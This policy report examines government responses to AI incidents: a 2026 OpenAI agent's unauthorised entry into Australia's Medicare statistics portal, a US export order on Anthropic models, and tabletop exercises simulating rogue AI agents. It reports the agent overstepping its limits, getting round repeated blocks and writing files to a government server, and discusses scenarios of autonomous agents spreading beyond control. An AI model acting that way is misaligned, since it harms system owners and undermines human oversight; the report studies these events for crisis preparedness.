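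CISA took on most of the everyday work. It created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which The Washington Times (2024) described as a unit in which security and law-enforcement agencies could work more closely with technology companies. GAO reported that by 2023 CISA planned to make technical warnings easier to declassify and had agreements with 15 threat-intelligence companies to help agencies use its sharing system. The old complaints continued. According to Government Executive (2024), intelligence and defence officials still thought too much information was classified, and Justice Department officials said some companies feared that sharing information would expose them to antitrust claims.

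The review board never published the study of SolarWinds that the executive order had asked it to do first. It investigated other incidents, including a breach of Microsoft's hosted email service. Its April 2024 report on that breach led to another House hearing, where Smith had to testify (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, and it had not replaced them by the start of 2026. CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025. That autumn, the law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat data lapsed for six weeks before Congress temporarily revived it.

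A law that Congress passed in March 2022 will require companies that run vital services to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours, but at the start of 2026 CISA had still not finished the rule that would bring it into force. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a serious incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Mandia had wanted to keep this kind of public disclosure separate from the quicker, confidential warning.

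## Two AI cases from 2026

In the SolarWinds case, the American government learned of a break-in because a company chose to report that it had been breached. In 2026 the Australian government also depended on a company, but this time the company's software had carried out the break-in. On 19 June an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, with little supervision. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard about the breach three months later. A week before the breach, the US government had ordered another developer to cut off foreign users from two AI models, apparently because of a tip.

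The Australian case is unusually well documented. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The messages are good evidence of when people sent and read them, but they come from the government's side.

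### From the breach to the announcement

The agency Services Australia runs the website, a portal that researchers often use for aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the portal.

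The table's entries up to the 15 September confirmation come from Information Age. Albanese gave the dates for the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency) and for the minister in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Gallagher's account of the technical briefing is in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

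| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fri 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent entered the portal |
| By Wed 12 Aug | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| Thu 10 Sept, 02:42 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia |
| Fri 11 Sept, 14:12 | Services Australia's security staff found the email |
| Mon 14 Sept | They began checking its claims and alerted other technology executives |
| Tue 15 Sept | They confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate |
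| About 17 or 18 Sept | Services Australia told Gallagher |
| Sat 19 Sept | The news reached the Prime Minister's office |
| Tue 22 Sept | Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI |
| Thu 24 Sept | Albanese announced the breach |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, and the Associated Press corrected its report to match. The two dates are compatible because it was still 18 June in the United States. The entry for 19 September combines Albanese's statement that he and his office heard "on the weekend" with Information Age's count of nine days from OpenAI's email.

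### Twelve weeks at OpenAI

The breach was announced after 97 days, and OpenAI told no one in Australia for the first 83. The company may not have known about it for up to 54 of those 83 days. Its security staff found the incident while reviewing what Information Age calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australian agencies had also missed the breach, and Albanese promised that an inquiry would look into why. But OpenAI had more reason to be watching, because it had sent a model without the usual safeguards onto the public internet.

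The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI's security team had written the incident down by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The team may have known earlier, so 29 days is the minimum. Some of the wait may have been justified, because OpenAI was going through that many runs and had to work out which organisations its models had affected and what they had done to each. Still, the email was short, and OpenAI could have sent most of it in August with a note that the review was continuing. Kevin Mandia had asked for this kind of early technical warning after SolarWinds.

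Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, so it had been open since June, and anyone who found it could have used it. For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew about the flaw in a government server and the server's owner did not.

Albanese complained that the warning came late and that OpenAI had sent it to what he called "just the public mailbox". He said he put this to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that Altman accepted it, though a reporter's question interrupted Albanese before he could finish saying what Altman had accepted. OpenAI's first public reply was less contrite and did not address the delay. "We notified the organizations," a spokesperson told Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, adding that the company was providing technical information to help with their investigations.

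The mailbox was a more reasonable choice than Albanese made it sound. Services Australia had set it up to receive security tips from the public, and a researcher who had found a flaw would have been right to use it. But OpenAI was reporting that its own model had entered a government server, and it should have telephoned somebody senior. The company soon stopped defending itself. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised and wrote that it "should have handled our response better". *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that the company accepted it should have notified the government promptly. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to Australian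 lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the incident.

### Two weeks in Canberra

The email then went unread for almost 36 hours, until Services Australia's security staff found it during what they called a daily sweep of the inbox. It had arrived before 3 am on Thursday, so a daily sweep should have found it that day. Information Age does not explain why it didn't. When a reporter asked Albanese how long the email had sat in the mailbox, he talked instead about what had happened on 15 September. The answer became public only when the emails were tabled.

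Staff started to triage the email on Friday afternoon but did not begin validating its claims until Monday. Somebody could probably have started over the weekend, because the agency's security operations centre works day and night and its analysts joined in on Monday night. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that a 2024 audit found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The auditors were mainly worried about whether the agency could keep running after a major attack.

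The staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and told the Signals Directorate the same day, but the news took two or three more days to reach Gallagher and four to reach the Prime Minister's office. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute also did not hear until nine days after OpenAI's email. The delay in telling the institute is the strangest, because the institute was the government's own source of AI expertise and could have explained why an agent that broke into a website by itself was worth a minister's attention.

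Some of the checking was sensible, because a public inbox for security tips receives mistakes and hoaxes, and an email supposedly from OpenAI could have been either. But staff could have called OpenAI on Friday afternoon to find out whether the message was real, and the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. They could also have told the minister's office that they had received a serious claim and would know more by Tuesday. NHS Digital had likewise said nothing in the first hours of WannaCry because it wanted to be sure.

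The delay in Canberra probably did little harm, since the agent had finished three months earlier and OpenAI had found no sign that it kept any access. The staff also did not need Albanese's permission to start fixing the server. But if the agent had still been active, a warning emailed in the middle of the night would have taken a day and a half to reach the people able to stop it.

### What changed on the way up

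OpenAI's email reported that the portal had a flaw and that an OpenAI model had used it. OpenAI framed the email as a report of a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one. On Monday, the agency's head of cyber security, Garrett McDonald, gave other executives an "initial heads-up"; the part that Information Age quotes refers to "a potential vulnerability". The phrase was accurate, and cautious about a claim nobody had checked. But IT departments deal with potential vulnerabilities routinely, and an executive who heard only that phrase would have had no reason to call a minister.

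The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* describes the same problem at a more senior level. It found that officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so nobody considered its wider implications across government early on. The existing procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind".

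The findings about what the agent had done also changed as people passed them on. OpenAI's email reported that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back "a small test file". OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything.

Albanese kept most of this caution. He said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, and that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Citing advice from Services Australia, he said the agent had also written files to the internal server, and he added that investigators were still looking into this. OpenAI had mentioned a single test file. It is unclear from either account whether investigators had found more than one or Albanese was using the plural loosely.

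Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was in New York, was much firmer the same day. "No individual's medical data was accessed here," he said, in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He had good grounds for saying so, because the portal held aggregate statistics. But he also said the system "has not been in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with an agent writing to the server. He may have meant the agency's wider network, where Albanese had reported no sign of compromise.

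Some press reports made the incident sound worse than it was. Smalley and Greig described the portal as containing "private information", although they noted that the agents had not accessed medical records. "Non-public" was the accurate term. On a health website, "private" suggests patient data, but Marles said the information was not particularly sensitive and that the government had since published it.

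The number of systems involved was uncertain too. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. In its apology, OpenAI referred to several government websites that its models had accessed without authorisation. But the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare had failed, and a minister could learn little about the damage from a total that combined attempts with successful entries.

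### Whether it was a hack

People described the event in different terms. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) used the bluntest verb, "hacked". Albanese said the agent had "infiltrated" a government website. OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed sites "in ways they were not authorised to", and had earlier said that the models "took actions we did not intend".

"Hack" is a fair word for what the agent did. By Albanese's account, the site had repeatedly blocked its requests and it found a way round, which would ordinarily be called hacking if a person did it. But the word misleadingly suggests that somebody at OpenAI wanted to get in. Marles tried to make this distinction by comparing the portal's protection to a fence that was not very high. He said the agent had climbed it, and "it was unintended. It wasn't asked to." "Hacked Medicare" also suggests that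 the agent had reached the insurance system and its patients, when it had entered a statistics site.

The choice of word had practical consequences because officials had separate procedures for a hack by a criminal or foreign state and for a flaw reported by a helpful stranger. The incident looked like a reported flaw when the email arrived, but it looked like a hack when the Prime Minister spoke. He asked the taskforce, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence, and he said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A reporter asked him whether a foreign state might be behind the agent, which was a natural question about a hack but one OpenAI had already answered in its own account.

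### Relying on OpenAI for the facts

The government could search its own server for files the agent had left and check whether the flaw was real, and the Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. But only OpenAI had records of what it had asked the agent to do, why the agent had carried on after being blocked, and whether other OpenAI models had done the same elsewhere.

Albanese's account shows the gaps this left. He told reporters that OpenAI's research team had been using a model to look into spending on medicines, and that he assumed the reasons were commercial. OpenAI later described the activity as internal training and evaluation, so the agent may have been looking up medicine prices only because somebody had set it a practice task. Whether OpenAI wanted the information or was only testing its model matters to a government considering criminal charges, and Albanese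 was guessing about it in public 14 days after the company's first email.

OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia on 10 September, but the technical briefing did not take place until 22 September. Gallagher said the government had not been confident before then that it knew what the agent had done. Twelve days was a long time to wait for a full explanation from the only people who could give one, and OpenAI was not solely to blame for the delay.

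OpenAI also had some control over when the public found out. The tabled messages show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. They had some reason to worry, because in the week before Albanese's announcement OpenAI had introduced a new framework for investigating and disclosing unauthorised actions by its models. When a reporter asked Albanese about the timing of his announcement, he replied that it had been about "ascertaining the facts". The briefing two days earlier supports his explanation, although his staff's messages suggest that fear of OpenAI announcing first also played a part.

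OpenAI's reassurances also need some caution. When the company said it had "no evidence" that the model read personal records, it meant that it had searched its logs and found none, and it had an interest in that result. The claim is believable here because the portal was not supposed to hold such records and the government could check the server. A ministry whose system did hold patients' records would need its own logs before repeating a developer's assurance to the public.

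### What Australia has done since

Gallagher said Services Australia had closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. By the end of September, the government had ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. The government also referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI, and OpenAI admitted at an inquiry hearing that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

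*Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the government accepted the rapid review's 18 recommendations, which it released on 10 November. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the government did not release the findings that day. One recommendation is to consider making AI developers report safety incidents within a fixed time. According to the same account, the government will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence would suit a case like this one, in which a company's system did something that no employee had told it to do.

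The government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Several of the review's proposals address the dependence on developers. It suggests placing officials in AI companies, exchanging staff with them, and encouraging the companies to do more of their research in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. Officials who had worked at OpenAI would probably have understood the email sooner and known whom to call, but they might also have become too ready to accept a developer's explanations.

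The review examined the government's conduct less closely. PM&C ran it with Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and other bodies that had handled the incident. Its executive summary calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but does not mention that the email went unread for a day and a half. It concludes that technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator need to share information better, which addresses the delays after 15 September. A developer with the coordinator's direct telephone number could have avoided the earlier delays.

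### The American order on Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The department relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which can find security flaws in software. Banks and hospitals can use this ability to repair their systems, but attackers can use it to break into them, so Anthropic restricts it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published four days after the order, reports that the department acted "apparently because another company tipped it off" to a loophole in those restrictions that foreign adversaries might exploit.

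The Brennan Center does not name the company that gave the tip or say who in the department assessed it. The Center is a critic of the administration's AI policy, and it wrote "apparently", so there may have been other reasons. Some people suspected a connection to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but the administration's allies denied the connection.

Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary, classified testing of advanced models. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, and gave Commerce only a consultative role. Commerce acted before the testing could begin. If the department relied on the tip alone, it took a drastic step on the word of a company that may have been Anthropic's competitor. Testing the loophole first might not have taken long, since a quick test had been enough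 to establish what WannaCry's kill switch did.

The restriction was also poorly matched to the stated danger. American users can exploit a loophole in a model's safeguards too, and a foreign intelligence service can often find an American account to use. The restriction would also have cut off foreign hospitals and banks that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

In Australia, the developer had the facts, but the government did not hear them until 12 weeks after the breach. The US government made its decision before its own testers could examine the problem. Acting quickly was not necessarily a mistake, since the department could restore access if the tip proved wrong, much as Maersk could have reconnected its network after a needless shutdown. But a temporary measure needs a stated reason so that experts can tell when the danger has passed. The Brennan Center described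 the department's national security concerns as "vaguely specified".

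## Exercises that simulate an AI crisis

Most of the evidence on how officials might decide during an AI emergency comes from tabletop exercises, because neither of the 2026 cases shows leaders dealing with an AI system while it was still doing harm. The Australian government heard about OpenAI's agent three months after it had finished, and the American order on Claude Fable 5 concerned something people might do with the model.

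The US government held its first exercise simulating an AI crisis in June 2024. More than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia working on how to share information about threats, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA, which ran the exercise, did not disclose what incident they simulated. It later held a second, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In *Thoughts*, the blogger josephtlucas praised CISA's work but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem and that organisers should ask which particular facts each organisation lacks.

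The exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, come closer to answering that question. Participants play senior decision makers in crises caused by advanced AI, up to artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that could match people at every intellectual task, though definitions vary). Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so. Many had nothing to do with cyberattacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) drew on 26 games about economic and social disruption.

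### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Four groups played Robot Insurgency over two months beginning in spring 2025, each for two hours and without preparation. The participants acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials agree on advice to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and ran the meeting. In each of two rounds, a subject expert briefed the group and answered questions, and the participants then discussed options that, in the scenario, their staffs had drawn up.

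*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that opened with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks abroad. Nobody knew who was behind it. By the second round, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories. Nobody controlled them or knew their goals, and they did not communicate.

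Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seven were current or former principals (very senior officials), ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND pooled the results, so readers cannot tell whether people who had sat in such meetings chose differently from people who had only studied them.

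### Deciding before anyone knew who was responsible

Every group spent part of the first round trying to work out who had attacked, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted immediate help from China to lock down networks before the agent spread. They thought it would be very hard for the United States to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

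A wrong guess about the attacker could have been disastrous. Blaming China for the work of a rogue agent would have set the United States against a country whose help it needed, while the agents went on spreading. If China was responsible and participants blamed a rogue agent, they would have discussed American defences with the attacker. The participants' main options depended on who the attacker was, whereas officials who suspected Iraq in 1998 could keep patching machines while investigators checked, because the patches were useful whoever the intruders were.

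The possible culprits also overlap more than these options suggest. A government might release an AI agent and lose control of it, or a criminal might steal one. Participants recognized this and asked for ways to establish where an agent came from, who owned it and whether the attack was an accident. Knowing that software chose the targets does not show who, if anyone, started it. OpenAI's agent found its own way into the Medicare portal, but OpenAI had given it the task.

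Participants in every run suggested that the government invest in attributing AI-enabled attacks faster. They also looked for "no-regret" options, measures they could take whoever was responsible. These were to strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In a real emergency, these options would probably help sooner than the investment in attribution, since leaders could act on them in the first hours.

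Calling these options "no-regret" overstates how safe they are. Isolating a data centre cuts off any hospital or bank whose software runs there, and the government will regret doing so if the data centre turns out to be clean. The participants knew that their emergency measures could do a lot of economic and social harm, and asked for estimates that nobody could supply. They could choose a no-regret option without knowing who the attacker was, but they still needed to know how likely it was that a particular system was infected.

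Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would make them favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. By contrast, the FBI's centre during ILOVEYOU and NHS Digital during WannaCry held back until they were surer of the facts. The difference may be that 26 people were already dead in the scenario, or that nobody in the room would have to answer for a needless shutdown, but the exercise can't separate these explanations.

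### After the agents were identified

In the second round, every group wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and would presumably have ruined equipment the defenders needed too. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far. They concluded the country would have to rely on what it had prepared in advance, such as backup systems for finance, food and health care.

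All four groups now wanted to work with China and other countries. They doubted that diplomats could arrange this in time, so they asked for a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, to be set up before any crisis. They also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the confusion, and wanted ways to deter it.

Some participants in each run argued that only AI could defend against attacks by AI, and wanted to keep developing it during the crisis. This is hard to combine with isolating data centres, which AI developers need for their research. Smith and colleagues do not describe how any group reconciled the two.

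Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The participants agreed that the government needed a clear message but disagreed about what it should ask people to do.

According to the detailed findings, only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government would need another trusted way to communicate. This is surprising, because people responding to real outbreaks ran into this problem within hours in 1988, 2000 and 2017. The other groups may have overlooked it because the participants were sitting around a table and could talk easily.

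### Questions nobody could answer

Participants in every run asked whether the government could shut down only the riskiest robots, vehicles and control systems. That would require knowing which machines were in use and which companies, some of them abroad, could switch them off. It was also unclear whether machines that the agents had taken over would obey a command to stop, so some participants suggested building physical switches into them. But two groups worried about the security and civil rights problems of putting shutdown switches in so many products.

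They had a similar problem with infrastructure. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable systems to unplug, but fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. A sector such as energy includes many separate sites, so an operator could not tell from the list whether to disconnect.

The groups also wanted a psychological analysis of the agents, including what motivated them and how to communicate with them. Nobody could provide one because the scenario gave the agents no known motive. In a real crisis, experts might have logs of the agents' actions or a copy of the model to test, and participants asked for the means to capture and study one quickly. The question about selective shutdown, however, concerns the real United States, so officials can find out now which machines they could switch off and whom they would have to call.

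Participants noted that most people with the relevant AI expertise work for private companies, and that the government would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what an AI system was doing. They were unsure whether the government should build its own team of analysts or arrange to borrow the companies' experts. The exercise could not properly test borrowing experts because all the roles were government posts. Nobody played the company that had built the agents, although a real committee would probably have wanted to speak to it first.

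### Three European governments and FlowGPT

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which the developer was central to the scenario. RAND Europe created the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. At each session, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as members of a cabinet.

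In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers who acted against the company would be admitting their own failure and damaging a national asset. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which meant anyone could download and run it. Ministers could no longer stop the attacks by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

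| | Robot Insurgency | European exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Four | Three |
| Participants | 50, including 17 current or former officials | 45 to 60 senior officials |
| Roles | The Principals Committee | A national cabinet |
| First round | A deadly attack by an unknown attacker | Criminals misuse a state-backed model |
| Second round | Autonomous AI agents turn out to be responsible | An open-weight competitor appears |
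| Main uncertainty at first | Who was responsible | Whether this was a national crisis, and how dangerous the model was |

The European officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a more routine problem, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. The American groups had less reason to debate this because their scenario began with 26 deaths. They argued instead about who the attacker was, while the European scenario had already described the attackers as criminals. Participants' arguments depend a good deal on what the designers leave open, so these exercises are not evidence that Americans care more about attribution or that Europeans are slower to recognize a crisis.

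The officials had no reliable way to evaluate FlowGPT. They depended on what its developer chose to tell them, including the developer's own assessment of the risks, which might be biased. The designers had built some of this dependence into the scenario, but the finding is believable because the Australian government was in much the same position with OpenAI. A similar problem arose in Two Moonshots, another RAND scenario, in which an American company tells Washington that it has already achieved artificial general intelligence and asks for immediate support. According to Girven, the need for credible technical verification was a common theme across six runs.

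Shamir and colleagues also report a suggestion that governments could reduce the dependence by using public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. This might work with a national company like FlowGPT's developer, but it would do little about a foreign company that had already released its model to everyone.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The planning focused on educating members of Congress. OpenAI said that its teams worked through a range of scenarios and did not regard them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If Curi's account is complete, the companies practised dealing with politicians after a disaster more than warning officials during one.

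The European officials also judged that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence. A water company that learns which program the attackers are exploiting can block it, while a national appeal for vigilance doesn't tell its engineers what to do. Nobody in the exercise played the water company, so this judgement comes only from people who send advice. WannaCry supports it, though, since one specific message could have kept hospitals from switching off a safe email system.

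### Why the results are not forecasts

These exercises leave out much of what makes a real crisis difficult. Before the Principals Committee meets, somebody has already detected the attack, produced an intelligence assessment and decided to bring it to the committee. An expert is in the room and has time to answer questions. In a real attack, that expert might be busy with the affected machines, disagree with another expert, or have sent a warning that nobody had read. The exercise also ends before any operator has to carry out an order. A two-hour discussion cannot test whether defenders would notice an attack, which the military exercise of 1997 did test.

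The participants were not typical leaders, either. RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from national security agencies and others who had shown an interest in AI policy. A real cabinet would include members who had barely thought about the subject and might need much longer to understand the briefing.

Some of the participants' requests are partly RAND's interpretation, because note-takers recorded both what people asked for and what their discussion implied they would find useful. RAND had also set out to identify missing capabilities and plans, so it was always likely to produce a list of them. The list is still useful, but its length does not measure how badly prepared the United States is.

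The choice of scenario also matters. RAND's team chose to focus on loss of control over AI because the harm could be very large, though they acknowledged that it was unclear how this would happen. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that hand-picked scenarios can distort the government plans based on them. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats.

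Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing scenarios that covered every combination of a few basic features, such as whether the harm was intended. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. This result fits the RAND groups' wish for diplomatic channels, but it is weak support because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and had covered only 13 of 65 capabilities.

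Before Russia invaded Ukraine, RAND researchers had spent eight years designing and running tabletop wargames involving Russia, most of them about defending the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) examined why Russian forces had performed worse in Ukraine than in the games. Some difference was to be expected, since most of the games simulated a different war. But analysts had studied the Russian army for decades, and they know far less about how a rogue AI agent would behave.

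An exercise would depend less on its script if the opponent chose its own moves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried this in July 2026 with members of two House committees. The members played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. This is a reasonable way to imitate a government with a long record, but there is no comparable record for training an agent to play a runaway AI system.

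Girven says RAND's series aims for preparedness, not prediction, and the exercises are much better suited to that. They can show that a role or a piece of information is missing. If experienced officials keep asking which machines they can switch off, and nobody knows the answer or whom to ask, four runs are enough to justify finding out. Other organisers have heard similar complaints. After an April 2025 simulation of a possible loss of control at an AI company, one participant, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). He might have been wrong about what the government had prepared, but that is easy to check.

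Four discussions among 50 people, most of them analysts, cannot show how often real leaders would make the wrong decision, such as blaming China for something an AI agent had done. Participants do not face the consequences of recommending a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. Some people are bolder when nothing is at stake and others are more careful when colleagues are taking notes, so the exercises could overstate or understate how aggressively leaders would act.

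The first four runs also did not test whether the capabilities on RAND's list would help. RAND planned to test this by rerunning the scenario with groups who could analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or whose infrastructure was better protected. If those groups still made much the same choices, faster attribution would matter less than the original participants believed.

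## How to structure advice in an AI emergency

To get good advice in the first hour of an AI emergency, a government has to decide beforehand who advises, who may act without asking, how serious an incident must be before somebody wakes a minister, and whom to call at the company that built the system. Each part of the arrangement described here responds to a failure in an earlier crisis. Nobody has tested the parts together, and the thresholds are starting points that a government should adjust after its own exercises.

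### One adviser and a deputy

The government should name one lead adviser before a crisis, so that the minister knows whose call to take. During WannaCry, officials needed almost six hours to settle which body was leading the response. The adviser should be technical enough to question an engineer and should meet the minister before the crisis.

If every report goes through one lead, everyone else waits while the lead is on the phone, and the minister may hear only the lead's theory of what is happening. A deputy with the same authority should take any call the lead doesn't answer within five minutes, keep a log, and take over when the lead sleeps. The lead should control only the advice that goes to the minister. Engineers must stay free to compare notes and publish fixes, as Berkeley's did in 1988 without asking permission.

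In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a national security committee for AI, which the White House science office and the National Security Council would run together. Such a committee is well suited to writing plans and settling which agency does what. But a group with two heads is poorly suited to answering an urgent call at night, so it would still need to appoint a duty adviser.

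### Acting without asking

The malware that hit Maersk spread in seven minutes, too fast for anyone to get a minister's approval before responding. The lead and deputy should have authority in advance to take reversible steps from a short written list, such as pausing an AI agent, cancelling its passwords or disconnecting the servers it runs on. Operators should help write the list because they know which disconnections do lasting harm. For example, disconnecting a server for an hour could interrupt a patient's scan, and the patient may wait weeks for another.

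Delegation weakens accountability because an unelected official could stop a public service. The delegated authority should have a spending limit and expire after four hours unless the minister renews it. The adviser should tell the minister's office as soon as the order goes out. CISA's power to issue emergency directives to civilian agencies has similar limits. According to CNAS, CISA must use "the least intrusive means possible" for the "shortest period practicable".

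Someone not involved in the response should also review each use of the authority. CNAS wants an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to demand documents. The old Cyber Safety Review Board had neither and completed only three major investigations.

Orders and reports need a backup channel: a printed list of numbers, phones from a second provider and an agreed place to meet. Software can now imitate a person's voice, so anyone who learned the emergency number might cause a shutdown with one convincing call. The person who receives an order should ring back on the printed number before carrying it out. This takes a minute, and it would also have settled the argument between MIT and Berkeley in 1988. A monthly test call would catch numbers that have gone out of date. Plans become outdated too. The US government published its national plan for cyber incidents in 2016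 and, according to CNAS, did not substantially revise it for eight years.

### When to wake a minister

Officials who fear raising a false alarm tend to wait until they are sure. Participants in the European exercises wanted thresholds agreed in advance, which would leave officials less to debate. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) looked at cases in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous AI system. It found no clear threshold for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

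A severity scale could look like this:

| Level | What has happened | Who hears, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system did something unauthorised inside its owner's network and has stopped | The duty adviser, the same day |
| 2 | It entered someone else's network, or there is at least a 5% chance that it is still acting outside its limits | The lead adviser within 15 minutes and the minister's office within an hour |
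| 3 | There is at least a 20% chance that it will kill people, stop an essential service or spread between organisations within a day | The minister within 15 minutes, at any hour |
| 4 | It has killed people or stopped an essential service, or it is spreading and nobody can stop it | The head of government within 15 minutes, then allies |

OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal would have been a level 2 incident. The minister's office would have heard within an hour of staff reading the company's email, even if staff had not yet checked it. The minister actually learned of the breach about a week later.

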